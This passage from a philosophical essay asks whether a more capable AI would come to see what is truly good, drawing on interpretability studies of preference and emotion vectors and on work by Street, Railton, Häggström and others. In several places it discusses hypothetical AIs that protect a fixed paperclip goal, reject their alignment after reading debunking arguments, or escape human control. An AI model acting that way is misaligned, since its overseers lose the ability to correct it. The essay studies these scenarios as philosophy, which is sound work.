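Language models don't usually have a separate part designed to rate options, but they reliably choose some tasks over others. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these choices in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They distinguish between representing something as good and representing a descriptive feature of it, such as an ice cream's coldness.

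Gilg and colleagues offered each model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which it chose, and scored how much it favoured each task. They then tried to predict the scores from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which the researchers call the preference vector.

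To check that the probe wasn't just recognising topics or harmful wording, they told Gemma to play an evil character. They used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. Normally the probe scored Gemma's activations an average of 4.52 points higher for the harmless tasks, but with the evil character it scored them 1.15 points higher for the harmful ones. A similar probe on a program that only encodes the meaning of text still scored the harmless tasks higher. The Gemma probe's scores also shifted to match smaller changes to the instructions, such as adding "you adore cheese".

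The preference vector also affects what Gemma does. When Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, they could move the chance that Gemma would choose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. But the same methods did not control Qwen's choices in this way, and the researchers also found several other, unrelated directions that predict preferences.

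In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its activations to find a vector for each emotion. They then asked the model to choose between activities, two at a time, from a list of 64, and rated the activities from its choices as chess players are rated from their games. Being trusted with something important to someone was rated 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

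Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. So the model's emotional representation of an activity affects its stated preference for that activity.

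These vectors represent emotions regardless of who has them, and they are active when Claude reads about a stranger's grief. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that records how Claude itself is feeling, though they note that the model could track this by looking back over the conversation. They do not claim that it feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the vectors alter the model's output but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. That is a good reason not to call them emotions, but a value appearance may not need to do so much, since Nora's tea can seem good to her without any such reorganisation.

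Whether these states are distinct from beliefs is less clear. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found more direct evidence of the same overlap. They gave the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and identified the main direction along which its activations varied. This direction predicted whether the model would support a statement. It also had a correlation of 0.995 with a direction that separated true from false claims about the order of letters in the alphabet.

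Steering along the direction also changed the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana", so the direction seems to have something to do with good and bad, not just with saying yes. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards a false answer, it often produced reasoning to support that answer. For example, it justified putting "ice" before "house" in alphabetical order on the grounds that "i" comes before "h".

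In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, we can reason correctly about the lines while they still look unequal. If a model's beliefs always changed in this way, it would be hard to say that something merely appeared good to it. But artificially changing the activations is a drastic intervention, and a strong enough illusion fools people too. A fairer test would be to give a model good evidence that a task it favours is worthless. If the model reasoned correctly from this evidence while the preference vector still gave the task a high score, the state would resemble Nora's desire for tea after her doctor's warning.

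These experiments also don't show that the states respond to real value. The preference vector counts as accurate if it predicts what the model will choose. It normally ranks harmless tasks above harmful ones, but with the evil character it reverses the ranking. If these rankings are appearances of value and value is real, at least one of them is an illusion, but comparing them with the model's choices can't show which.

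The change of character also makes it uncertain whose desires these are. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that the model kept across characters and found no clear sign of any. So we may have to ask separately whether the helpful assistant and the evil character would want what is good.

Even if we set that aside, Radioman could pass all their tests. Suppose the demon's chip scores everything he could do and makes him do whatever scores highest. The scores would predict his behaviour. They would change if the demon reset the chip to make him turn on televisions, and anyone who altered them could control what he did. Yet having the radio on wouldn't seem good to him. The tests show that a model has an internal ranking that guides its choices, but a ranking might not be enough for anything to appear good.

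### Whether value shows itself only in feeling

Perhaps Radioman lacks a feeling. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), William Joy suggests that a superintelligence might work out moral truths and revise its own values. The philosopher David Pearce replies that experiencing pain and pleasure "discloses the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value", and that nothing without feelings can know this metric. Someone in agony doesn't need an argument to show that agony is bad. Pearce thinks that alien animals could not evolve to find agony good and bliss bad, though they might conceivably see colours the other way round.

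Pearce says this runs counter to the orthogonality thesis. He also thinks digital computers will never feel anything, because they can't combine tiny bits of experience into a single mind as our brains do. He believes brains do this through quantum effects. He admits this is a minority view and thinks an experiment could settle the question. He thinks an unfeeling superintelligence could fill the universe with bliss or with suffering without understanding what it was really doing.

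That is very close to what Bostrom feared. Pearce would not call such a machine a full superintelligence, since it would be ignorant of a basic feature of the world, but it could still be superb at planning. If Pearce is right, the orthogonality thesis might hold for every digital computer but fail for minds that feel. Even for us, feeling may not be enough to see what is good, because Pearce says that evolution prevents most people from seeing that agony is bad whoever suffers it.

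In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu gives a more careful argument for a related view. He thinks we can reliably learn what our experiences are like by attending to them, and that we can tell pleasure is good in the same way we can tell a sound we hear is loud. *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, also by Sinhababu, compares this to noticing how bright the yellow of a lemon looks. He argues that other ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable because people have disagreed so widely about morality. For example, in the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as part of a happy ending. Sinhababu concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, since attending to pleasure is our only reliable source of moral belief.

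Sinhababu also thinks that feelings represent things as good or bad, and that they can be mistaken. A man with a conservative upbringing may feel guilty about having sex with another man, and his guilt misrepresents what he did as wrong. Likewise, if a paperclip maker took pleasure in paperclips, the pleasure would be good but would misrepresent the paperclips as good.

This would make feelings rather like Oddie's value appearances, except that they needn't move anyone to act. Sinhababu does not define moral concepts in terms of motivation, and he says his view is fully externalist. So a machine that felt pleasure, and learned from it that pleasure is good, might still not pursue anyone else's pleasure. To conclude from his view that the machine would want what is good, we would have to add Oddie's claim that the appearance of goodness is desire.

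Carlsmith rejects the idea that we have direct access to the value of pleasure, at least if value is something over and above the natural world. In that case, knowing exactly how a pleasure feels would acquaint us with the pleasure but not with its value. Sinhababu can avoid the objection because he thinks that goodness is pleasure, just as water is H<sub>2</sub>O. But this makes it less obvious that a machine needs feelings to detect what is good. If goodness is pleasure and pleasure is part of the natural world, a machine might detect it with a brain scanner, as a camera can detect yellow without seeing it as we do. It could also believe us when we say that pleasure is good.

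Sinhababu might answer that the machine would detect pleasure without representing it as good. On his theory, a pleasant feeling represents pleasure accurately because it resembles it, just as sharing a friend's sadness accurately represents how she feels. A scanner reading doesn't resemble pleasure. This difference matters only if a state has to resemble goodness to present something as good.

Functionalists define mental states by what they do, so they would say that a machine could have a desire if it had a state with the right causes and effects. *AI Wellbeing* describes a simulated town called Smallville, where a language model controls the characters. They store their experiences as sentences, reflect on the most important ones and make daily plans, which they revise as things happen. The essay argues that, on many popular theories, agents like these have beliefs and desires. Howells-Whitaker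 and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a machine without feelings could even have the capacity for a conception of the good, in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense. They don't believe that current systems have this capacity, or that future ones will acquire it unless somebody designs them to.

A functionalist can also explain how Radiowoman differs from Radioman without mentioning what either of them feels. She looks forward to the sound, is satisfied when it comes on and can say what attracts her, whereas his chip is connected to none of these responses. By this standard, a language model might be more like her than him, since whatever guides its choices can also affect its reasoning and what it says about those choices.

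But some theories that allow machines to have desires don't allow them the kind the argument needs. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, distinguishes desires that involve pleasure or displeasure from mere goal states, and thinks philosophers often confuse the two. *Smallville*'s planners might have only goal states. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* raises a similar possibility, that desires are genuine, and not mere compulsions, only if they are somehow connected to experience.

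The functionalist reply makes it easier to believe that things appear good to a machine, but it also makes those appearances less reassuring. If an appearance of goodness is just a state with a certain role in choosing, planning and reasoning, then rewards for paperclips could produce such a state as easily as anything good could. Pearce and Sinhababu connect appearance and value more closely, since they think that when we feel pleasure we experience something that really is good. But that connection would apply to a machine only if it could feel something.

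### Machines to which nothing appears good

People who warn that an AI might want something terrible are often talking about what it would do, not whether anything would appear good to it. *Learning to Want*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Such an AI may or may not also have desires and feelings like ours.

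If a machine wants paperclips only in this sense, its goal is not an illusion, and the argument from Stampe's and Oddie's theory doesn't apply to it. The machine might find better ways to make paperclips, discover mistakes in its plans and learn everything people have said about what matters, without coming any closer to wanting something else. Some other argument might show that its goal would change, but the argument from their theory doesn't limit what the goal could be.

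Some of a machine's behaviour might also depend on what appears good to it, while the rest comes from habits formed in training. Similarly, a woman who wants to visit a friend may still turn left at the junction out of habit. Even if greater capability corrected all the appearances, it would not change the habits.

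## Why a more capable perceiver can stay wrong about value

Suppose that things appear good to an AI and that value is real. The argument then depends on premise 4, that the AI's value appearances will become more accurate as it becomes more capable. These appearances can contain two kinds of error. Bias is error that recurs in the same direction, as when a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too heavy. Noise is error that varies at random, as when the needle wobbles. If you weigh yourself many times and take the average, the wobble cancels out, but the average is still three kilos too high.

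### Bias and noise

We can write how good an option seems as

S = V + b + ε

Here V is the option's true value, b is the bias and ε is the noise, which averages zero and has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of σ. The error is S − V. To measure its size whatever its direction, we square it and take the average:

E[(S − V)<sup>2</sup>] = E[(b + ε)<sup>2</sup>] = b<sup>2</sup> + 2bE[ε] + E[ε<sup>2</sup>] = b<sup>2</sup> + σ<sup>2</sup>

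The middle term disappears because the noise averages zero.

With a bias of 3 and noise of 4, the expected squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A more capable mind might reduce the noise by considering the option many times. Averaging 16 independent looks would cut the noise to 1 and the expected squared error to 10. Averaging 1,600 would cut the noise to 0.1 and the expected squared error to 9.01. More looks would never bring it below 9, because the bias is the same every time.

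Now suppose the perceiver has to choose between option A, which is worth 5 but seems 3 better than it is, and option B, which is worth 6 and has no bias. On average, A seems worth 8 and B seems worth 6, so A seems better by 2 even though it is worth less. If the noise on each option is independent and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two noises has a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance of picking A is then Φ(2/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

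| Noise (σ) | Expected squared error for A | Chance of picking A, the worse option | The same chance if B also seems 3 better than it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 64% | 43% |
| 1 | 10 | 92% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 9.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

As the noise falls, the perceiver sees A more accurately but chooses worse. B is the better option, and the perceiver sometimes chose it when a lot of noise made it seem better by chance, which no longer happens once perception is more precise.

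This happens only if the bias favours one option over the other by more than the difference in their value. If both options seem 3 better than they are, the biases cancel and less noise leads to better choices, as the last column shows. Less noise would also help if A's bias were below 1. But if a worthless warehouse of paperclips seems better to a paperclip maker than a saved town, its bias is large enough to mislead it. Premise 4 could then be true in that the machine's errors shrink, even as it becomes more and more certain to choose the warehouse. Greater capability supports the conclusion only if it reduces bias.

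### What could reveal a bias

A defender of the argument could reply that a capable mind would notice its bias and correct it. A cook who knows her oven runs hot sets it lower, and a machine that knew A seemed 3 too good could subtract 3. But the cook learned about her oven from a thermometer or burnt cakes. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) imagines an optometrist telling you that you seem to be blue-green colour-blind. You can't answer her by pointing at a wall and saying it is green, but you might answer her with labelled colour cards, because the labels don't depend on your eyes. It is less obvious what a mind could use to check its value appearances.

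A more capable AI could check whether its appearances of value are coherent. If A seems better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, at least one of these appearances is wrong. Checking for coherence can also expose errors that depend on the perceiver's position. On Monday, seeing the dentist on Friday may seem better to a man than months of toothache, but on Friday morning staying at home may seem better. Unless nearness in time affects how good the visit is, he has misjudged it at least once. But if anything involving paperclips always seems three units better to the AI than it is, the AI's ranking of its options can be perfectly consistent despite this error.

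The machine could also consult other perceivers. This works well if their errors are independent, since minds with quite different origins are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. But a thousand copies of one machine would have the same bias, so their average would be wrong by the same amount. If the machine consults people and they disagree with it, it learns that somebody is wrong, but not who, unless it already has some reason to think that people see value better than it does.

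In vision, the most useful check is to act. Someone who misjudges the height of a stair stumbles, and someone who misjudges the distance to a cup misses it when she reaches. Where the stair and the cup are doesn't depend on how they look, and she can feel her mistake without relying on her eyes. A machine that chooses A over B may get no such correction. Once it has A, A may still seem to be worth 8. If the warehouse holds fewer paperclips than the machine planned, it will find out, but it will learn only that it was wrong about the number of paperclips, not about their value.

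Some bad choices hurt. A child who eats too many sweets gets a stomach ache and may want fewer the next day. But she learns from the ache only because it seems bad to her, so she is using one value appearance to correct another. This is reasonable if the ache is a better guide to value than how good the sweets seemed. A mind to which nothing seemed bad except a shortage of paperclips would have only that appearance to learn from.

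### Learning from disappointment

In his chapter of Deonna and Lauria's collection, Peter Railton thinks that desires themselves learn from results. He describes a lawyer who has always wanted to become a partner in a leading New York firm. She succeeds, and discovers that this isn't the life she wants. A follower of Hume might say that she has only corrected her belief that partnership would lead to a satisfying life. Railton thinks that her desire has learned something too.

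On Railton's account, a desire begins with a favourable feeling towards something one pictures, such as being a partner. The feeling produces an expectation that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial, along with some motivation to bring it about. The desire then grows or weakens depending on whether the result is better or worse than expected. Railton argues that this can count as learning even though a desire is neither true nor false, because learning doesn't always mean acquiring a truth. A degree of confidence, such as being 70% sure of rain, isn't true or false either, but it can fit the evidence well or badly, and people learn by adjusting it.

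Suppose the lawyer expects partnership to feel like an 8, it feels like a 2, and each year her expectation moves halfway towards what she feels. It falls from 8 to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75, gradually approaching 2. Experience can remove a real bias in this way. Railton mentions advertisements that show watches on attractive, confident people. A man who buys the watch and finds his life much the same may want the next one less.

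However, the lawyer's expectation adjusts to how good partnership feels to her, which may differ from how good it is. Radiowoman, who wants radios on because a demon implanted the desire, feels satisfied whenever the sound starts. If she expects an 8 and feels an 8, she has no error to learn from, and she will keep wanting radios on even if having them on is worth nothing. Her pleasure may be good, as Sinhababu would say, but that doesn't make her right about radios. This kind of learning corrects mistakes about what we will like, so it corrects mistakes about value only to the extent that we like what is good.

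Railton has more than private pleasure in mind. He cites research suggesting that the brain systems involved in emotion also respond to whether other people treat each other fairly. Like Hume, he gives sympathy a large role. A man tempted to cheat his neighbour may be upset by the neighbour's distress, and so want the money less. He can learn about a good that isn't his own this way, but only if the distress upsets him. A machine could predict the distress perfectly without being upset.

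Railton argues only that such learning is possible in central cases of desire, and admits that it depends on which categories the learner can recognise and on whether its experience is representative. It also depends on the learner finding out, at least indirectly, how things went. For example, a woman who wants a forest to be standing in a thousand years won't live to see whether it is.

Even disappointment doesn't always change what people do. Railton relies on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but an addict's wanting may fail to adjust when her liking does, so that she goes on craving a drug that no longer gives her any euphoria.

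### Illusions that persist after correction

Correcting a belief about an option may not change how the option appears, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, describes a similar case involving desire. Tom, who loves chocolate, sees a rather dry cake with a lavish chocolate coating and wants a slice. A scientist then alters him so that any contact with chocolate will cause pain and cancel out the pleasure. Tom believes the scientist, so he now thinks that the coating, the cake's only attraction, is a reason not to eat it. He still feels inclined to have some when he looks at the coating.

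Some illusions of this kind are easy to recognise. McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, gives the example of Ruth, who feels a baffling desire to drink a can of paint. She knows that paint tastes awful and would make her sick, so she can dismiss the desire. McCormack holds that every felt desire is either an awareness of value or an illusion of value, and that people can sometimes just tell that they are aware of value. But often they can't tell the difference from the experience alone. A zoo visitor may recognise a zebra by sight and still be unable to tell it from a cleverly painted mule. To tell real value from illusion, people usually need to know something about their situation and their own tendencies, as Ruth does.

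Suppose the machine manages to work out that A is worth 5, although A still seems to be worth 8. If, in line with premise 5, it does what appears best to it, it will still choose A. It might instead act on its corrected belief, like a pilot in cloud who trusts her instruments over her sense of which way is up. But Oddie allows that one can believe something is valuable without desiring it, so the machine would need a further desire to follow its corrected beliefs, and following them would have to appear good enough to outweigh A's apparent lead of 2. Many people have such a desire, but recognizing that one's desires are biased doesn't guarantee having it.

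A machine might be able to retrain itself until A no longer seemed so good, whereas people can't retrain their eyes to see the Müller-Lyer lines as equal. But while A still seemed to be worth 8, the machine might protect its desire for A, as a paperclip-making AI would protect its goal.

### Evolution as a shared bias

If everyone had the same bias, consulting other people would not reveal it. According to Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, realists should suspect that humans share such a bias, because natural selection has enormously influenced what we value. Almost everywhere, people think that they have a reason to do what will keep them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. They could have thought the opposite, but a creature that took danger as a reason to go ahead would soon have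 died, and one that felt it should attack its young would have left few descendants.

Street thinks that selection worked on older tendencies to experience something as called for, rather than directly on considered judgements, which probably aren't inherited. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee seems to feel that it should help another that has groomed it. These tendencies are very like value appearances. Street also counts desires among the attitudes that evolution has shaped, so her argument threatens Oddie's theory as much as it does any theory of moral belief.

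Street then asks realists how these evolutionary influences are related to the truths about value. If there is no relation, it would take extraordinary luck for our values to be mostly right. If there is a relation, it is presumably that our ancestors did better because they could grasp what was really good. Street considers this explanation scientifically unacceptable. The success of devoted parents seems enough to explain why people are devoted to their children, whether or not children's lives have value independently of what anyone wants. She concludes that value depends on our attitudes, though she warns that her argument rests on evolutionary speculation.

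Oddie thinks that goodness causes desires. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. Even if Artiga is right, this shows only that our attitudes could have tracked value, and a realist still needs a reason to think they did.

Vavova reconstructs the argument about moral beliefs as follows:

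1. Moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. Evolution has influenced our moral beliefs.
3. Evolution favours what helps creatures survive and reproduce, whether or not it is morally true.
4. The beliefs that help creatures survive and reproduce differ from the moral truths.

Therefore, we have good reason to think that our moral beliefs are mistaken.

Thomas Nagel rejects the second premise because he is surer of moral realism than of the evolutionary story. Ronald Dworkin suggests we may just have been lucky. Vavova compares this reply to telling the optometrist that you are colour-blind but happened to get it right this time.

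A better reply is to look for a connection between survival and moral truth. David Enoch assumes that survival is generally good. If so, evolution pushed creatures towards moral truth by accident when it made them value survival and much that goes with it. One can argue the same way from the assumption that pain is bad. The obvious objection is that these assumptions are themselves moral beliefs, which the argument he is answering calls into question.

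Vavova thinks realists can answer this complaint. The fourth premise seems plausible to us because we already think morality is about more than having descendants. If we can't assume anything about morality, it could be about anything, including throwing ourselves off cliffs, and we can't tell whether evolution pushed us towards the truth or away from it. The argument would then give us no particular reason to think we are wrong. If we can assume a few things, such as that pain is bad, realists can use those assumptions too.

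This seems right as far as it goes. If some of a mind's value appearances are accurate and it is entitled to rely on them, it can use them like Vavova's colour cards to find errors in the rest, and greater intelligence should help it do so. But if its starting points are all wrong, a possibility Vavova describes by quoting Joshua Greene's summary, "garbage in, garbage out", reasoning from them more carefully won't help.

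Enoch's reply also doesn't carry over to machines. It depends on the fact that the pressure to survive, which shaped us, happens to favour something good. A machine's desires depend largely on its training, and if its designers rewarded it for making paperclips, that training favoured something worthless.

### What desires are for

Shaw draws a more hopeful lesson from our evolutionary history. Many desires, such as the desire to eat something sweet, just come over us, and Shaw wants to explain how these basic desires can make it rational to act. Scholars often say that a thing has a biological function if it exists today because its ancestors did something useful. The tongue's function is to help us swallow, for example, because tongues that did so helped their owners survive. Shaw argues that the mechanisms that produce our desires likewise exist because they moved our ancestors to eat,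 drink, flee and mate when doing so was useful.

A shopper passes a box of ripe strawberries. Their redness keeps drawing her attention, and she feels an impulse to treat it as a reason to eat them. Shaw thinks that in having this desire she is exercising a skill at recognising reasons, much like an archer's skill at shooting. Like an archer, she can miss. The mechanisms behind this skill work only in conditions like those in which they evolved, so a taste for sweetness that served someone's ancestors well may leave her worse off in a shop full of chocolate.

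Shaw therefore finds a reason to trust our desires in the same evolutionary history that leads Street to distrust them. Their disagreement is limited, because Shaw discusses only prudential reasons and assumes that we have such reasons to eat, drink and so on. Shaw also takes no position on whether reasons depend on what people want. So Shaw's account doesn't show that evolution attuned us to the kind of value that realists believe in, and the shopper can't learn what is good for anyone else from even a perfectly functioning desire for strawberries.

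The appeal to function offers even less reassurance about a machine, because its desires did not evolve to meet needs such as eating. If training gives its desires a function at all, that function is presumably to bring about whatever training selected for. A machine that wanted paperclips because training had rewarded that desire would then be working as it should, although on a realist view its desire would also be an illusion. Stampe requires desires to be fairly reliable guides to goodness, and a desire that reliably guided the machine to something else would not meet that condition.

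### An AI that learns where its values came from

A capable AI will be able to read Street's argument and apply it to itself. Dale and Saad (2024) consider what might happen then in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, where alignment is the problem of making sure that AI systems act on an appropriate set of values. They illustrate debunking with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it.

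An AI will know that humans chose its initial values. It will also know that natural selection shaped humans, that they reason imperfectly, and that they often influence others' values in ways that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad think an AI trained to take debunking arguments seriously might therefore question any attempt to align it with human values, much as some people reject the religion their parents taught them.

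Debunking shows only that a source is unreliable, so it doesn't by itself provide the correction that premise 4 predicts. Someone who finds out that her scale is faulty doesn't yet know whether it reads too high or too low, or by how much. Similarly, an AI that came to distrust its concern for people would not know from this what to want instead, and it might overcorrect. Dale and Saad give the example of an argument that people favour their own species because evolution made them tribal. An AI might accept the conclusion about species and then use the same reasoning to dismiss the importance of friends and family.

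They doubt that designers could solve the problem by keeping debunking arguments from an AI. The arguments draw on ideas scattered throughout its training data, and an AI that noticed the gap might infer that its designers had hidden something that would justify changing its values. Training it to accept some debunking arguments and reject others is also risky, partly because philosophers disagree about which ones are sound.

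Dale and Saad conclude that it is safer for an AI to change its values too little in response to these arguments than too much. Responding incorrectly could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. This advice makes sense if the AI's values are fairly good to begin with. An AI that started out wanting paperclips would mostly go on wanting them if it followed the advice, so Dale and Saad also want human overseers to be able to correct the AI's mistakes.

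One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks instead of to a single AI. One member might be a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they do overall, while another might follow common-sense morality. The parliament could act only if most or all members agreed, so an argument that misled one of them would usually lead to inaction. As a test, designers could give the members made-up evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the rules required consensus, one vote against would stop the killing. This protects against mistakes that members make independently, but members that had learned the same bias from similar training could still make the same mistake.

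## Whether seeing value comes with general intelligence

Greater intelligence may not remove a bias in how good something appears. But a defender of premise 4 could answer that no mind becomes generally intelligent without becoming good at detecting value.

Most of the evidence concerns whether intelligent minds know what is good, whereas premise 4 is about whether it appears good to them.

### A common root for knowledge and ethics

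Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, explores the possibility of a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to the ethical features of a situation. If there is one, nobody could remove a highly intelligent system's ethical sensitivity without badly damaging its ability to solve problems. People often picture ethics instead as a component that engineers would add to an already intelligent machine, in which case someone could remove it and leave the intelligence intact.

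Part of his case comes from child development. A baby depends on other people for almost everything, so she has to learn to predict them, which means working out what they want and believe. By nine months, infants can tell what someone is trying to do from their behaviour. A child may begin by assuming that other minds are like her own, but she predicts people better once she represents their wants as separate from her own. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule that they think is unfair or harmful. The learning that makes a child better at understanding the world also gives her a view of it that isn't centred on herself.

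Railton also points out that people know far more together than any of them could find out alone, and that this depends on sharing what they learn. He grants that a Machiavellian person can be intelligent and do well by exploiting others. But exploiting a community of inquirers is a different ability from building one, and he thinks the ability to build one is closer to what AI researchers ultimately want. Self-driving cars that pooled their data, for example, would learn to drive safely much sooner than if each kept its data to gain an advantage over the others.

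This is a good reason to expect intelligent machines to understand people and to cooperate when doing so serves their goals, but a weaker reason to expect them to care about anyone. For example, a thousand machines devoted to making paperclips could share their data honestly with one another and still treat everyone else as raw material.

In discussing empathy, Railton says he thinks a machine could simulate a person's feelings without having any, provided that it models them accurately and gives "intrinsic weight" to her goals when it compares its options. Accurate modelling plausibly improves with intelligence, but a con artist can model his victims very well without giving their goals any intrinsic weight.

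### Whether a general intelligence would reconsider its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on what Müller and Cannon call general intelligence, a mind like ours but much better at everything. The claim that it might want only paperclips relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find efficient means to a fixed goal. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal, but they think a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, since people do. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing.

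Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out his orders, with his general, who has to keep asking what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. A chess program that considers nothing beyond the board is like the soldier, and it threatens nobody. To be dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking would stop there. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo that, on the usual account, can think that it won't win if someone turns it off, but can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

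In reply, Häggström considers four ways in which a superintelligent machine might fail to act on better goals. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, which he rules out because a superintelligence can do anything we can. It might revise its goals but not act on the new ones, which he also rules out because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. It might be able to reflect but not bother, and he leaves open how often that would happen. Finally, it might reflect and keep its goal, which he thinks is what would usually happen, for the same reason that his paperclip maker wouldn't switch to preserving ecosystems.

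He also thinks the machine can have the thoughts that Müller and Cannon list. It can consider, as we can, whether killing everyone would be bad. It may not conclude that this would be bad, and that needn't be a failure of intelligence. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, but whether it concludes that killing everyone is bad also depends on what it means by "bad". If it means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad when it makes no difference to the number of wins. If it means something else, such as "reducing the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and reply, in Häggström's words, "Yes, but so what".

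He even suggests that our readiness to change our goals is a sign of confusion. People don't know what they ultimately want, so they try one aim after another until something suits them, while the machine knows exactly what it wants. The closest human example he gives is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. This is an odd example, because many addicts strongly wish they wanted something else, and few people would say that addicts see what is worth having more clearly than the rest of us do.

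Häggström's "so what" is a good answer to anyone who expects the machine's beliefs to reform it. To support premise 4, reflection would have to change how things appear, and sometimes it does. A man absorbed in his work may forget his daughter's concert, then want to go once he thinks about it. A machine that could step outside its task would likewise consider more things that might appeal to it. But a stranger could think about the same concert for an hour without wanting to go. Thinking about it made going seem good to the father only because he loves his daughter.

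Müller and Cannon consider a machine that has moral insight but no motivation to act on it. They doubt that this is possible, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. A machine without any motivation might be harmless, but the worry is about a machine that lacks only moral motivation and is still strongly motivated to win at Go.

### Values as a guide to what is relevant

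Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a machine with a single fixed goal could not be very intelligent because of the frame problem, which is that it is impossible to examine everything that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences to consider. That is more than there are particles in the universe, and ordinary life offers far more possibilities than chess. An intelligent creature therefore has to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant.

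According to Heylighen, values guide what animals do. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry at once, so it doesn't have to work out the consequences of eating it. He thinks a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no such guide. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making them, it would have to account for rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and endless other things.

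But chess is an awkward example for him, because programs play it superbly by estimating which positions are promising, as AlphaGo does in Go, and those estimates concern only winning. So a capable mind needs some sense of what matters for its purposes, but its purposes may be worthless or wicked. A skilled burglar may notice the locks and the jewellery in a house and ignore the family photographs.

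Heylighen's other argument applies only to language models, which learned from human writing. Nearly everything people have written about killing the innocent condemns it, so a model that learns to predict text learns the condemnation along with the facts. He says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it had read would make that a plausible next step.

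Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He thinks that systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm.

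These arguments give some reason to expect language models to be decent by default, since their knowledge and their values come from the same books. But that depends on how engineers currently build AI, and a machine that learned about the world mainly by doing experiments might learn the facts without the values. Heylighen also denies that language models have goals or feelings of their own. If he is right, premise 1 is false of them, and the values they have absorbed aren't desires. In Thorstad's exchange, GPT-4o only describes what it would do, and it might act differently.

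### Knowing what is good without its appearing good

Oddie distinguishes believing that something is good from its appearing good. On his view, a mind could have every true belief about value even if nothing appeared good to it, just as someone born blind can know which flowers are red.

Such a mind could acquire its beliefs by relying on other people's data, as the blind person does. This is possible even if, as Oddie holds, appearances are the data about value.

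In 1985, the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man, EVR, who seems to have come fairly close. He was a successful accountant until, at 35, an operation to remove a brain tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. His scores on intelligence tests remained well above average. But he went into business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt, he couldn't keep a job, and he was divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours.

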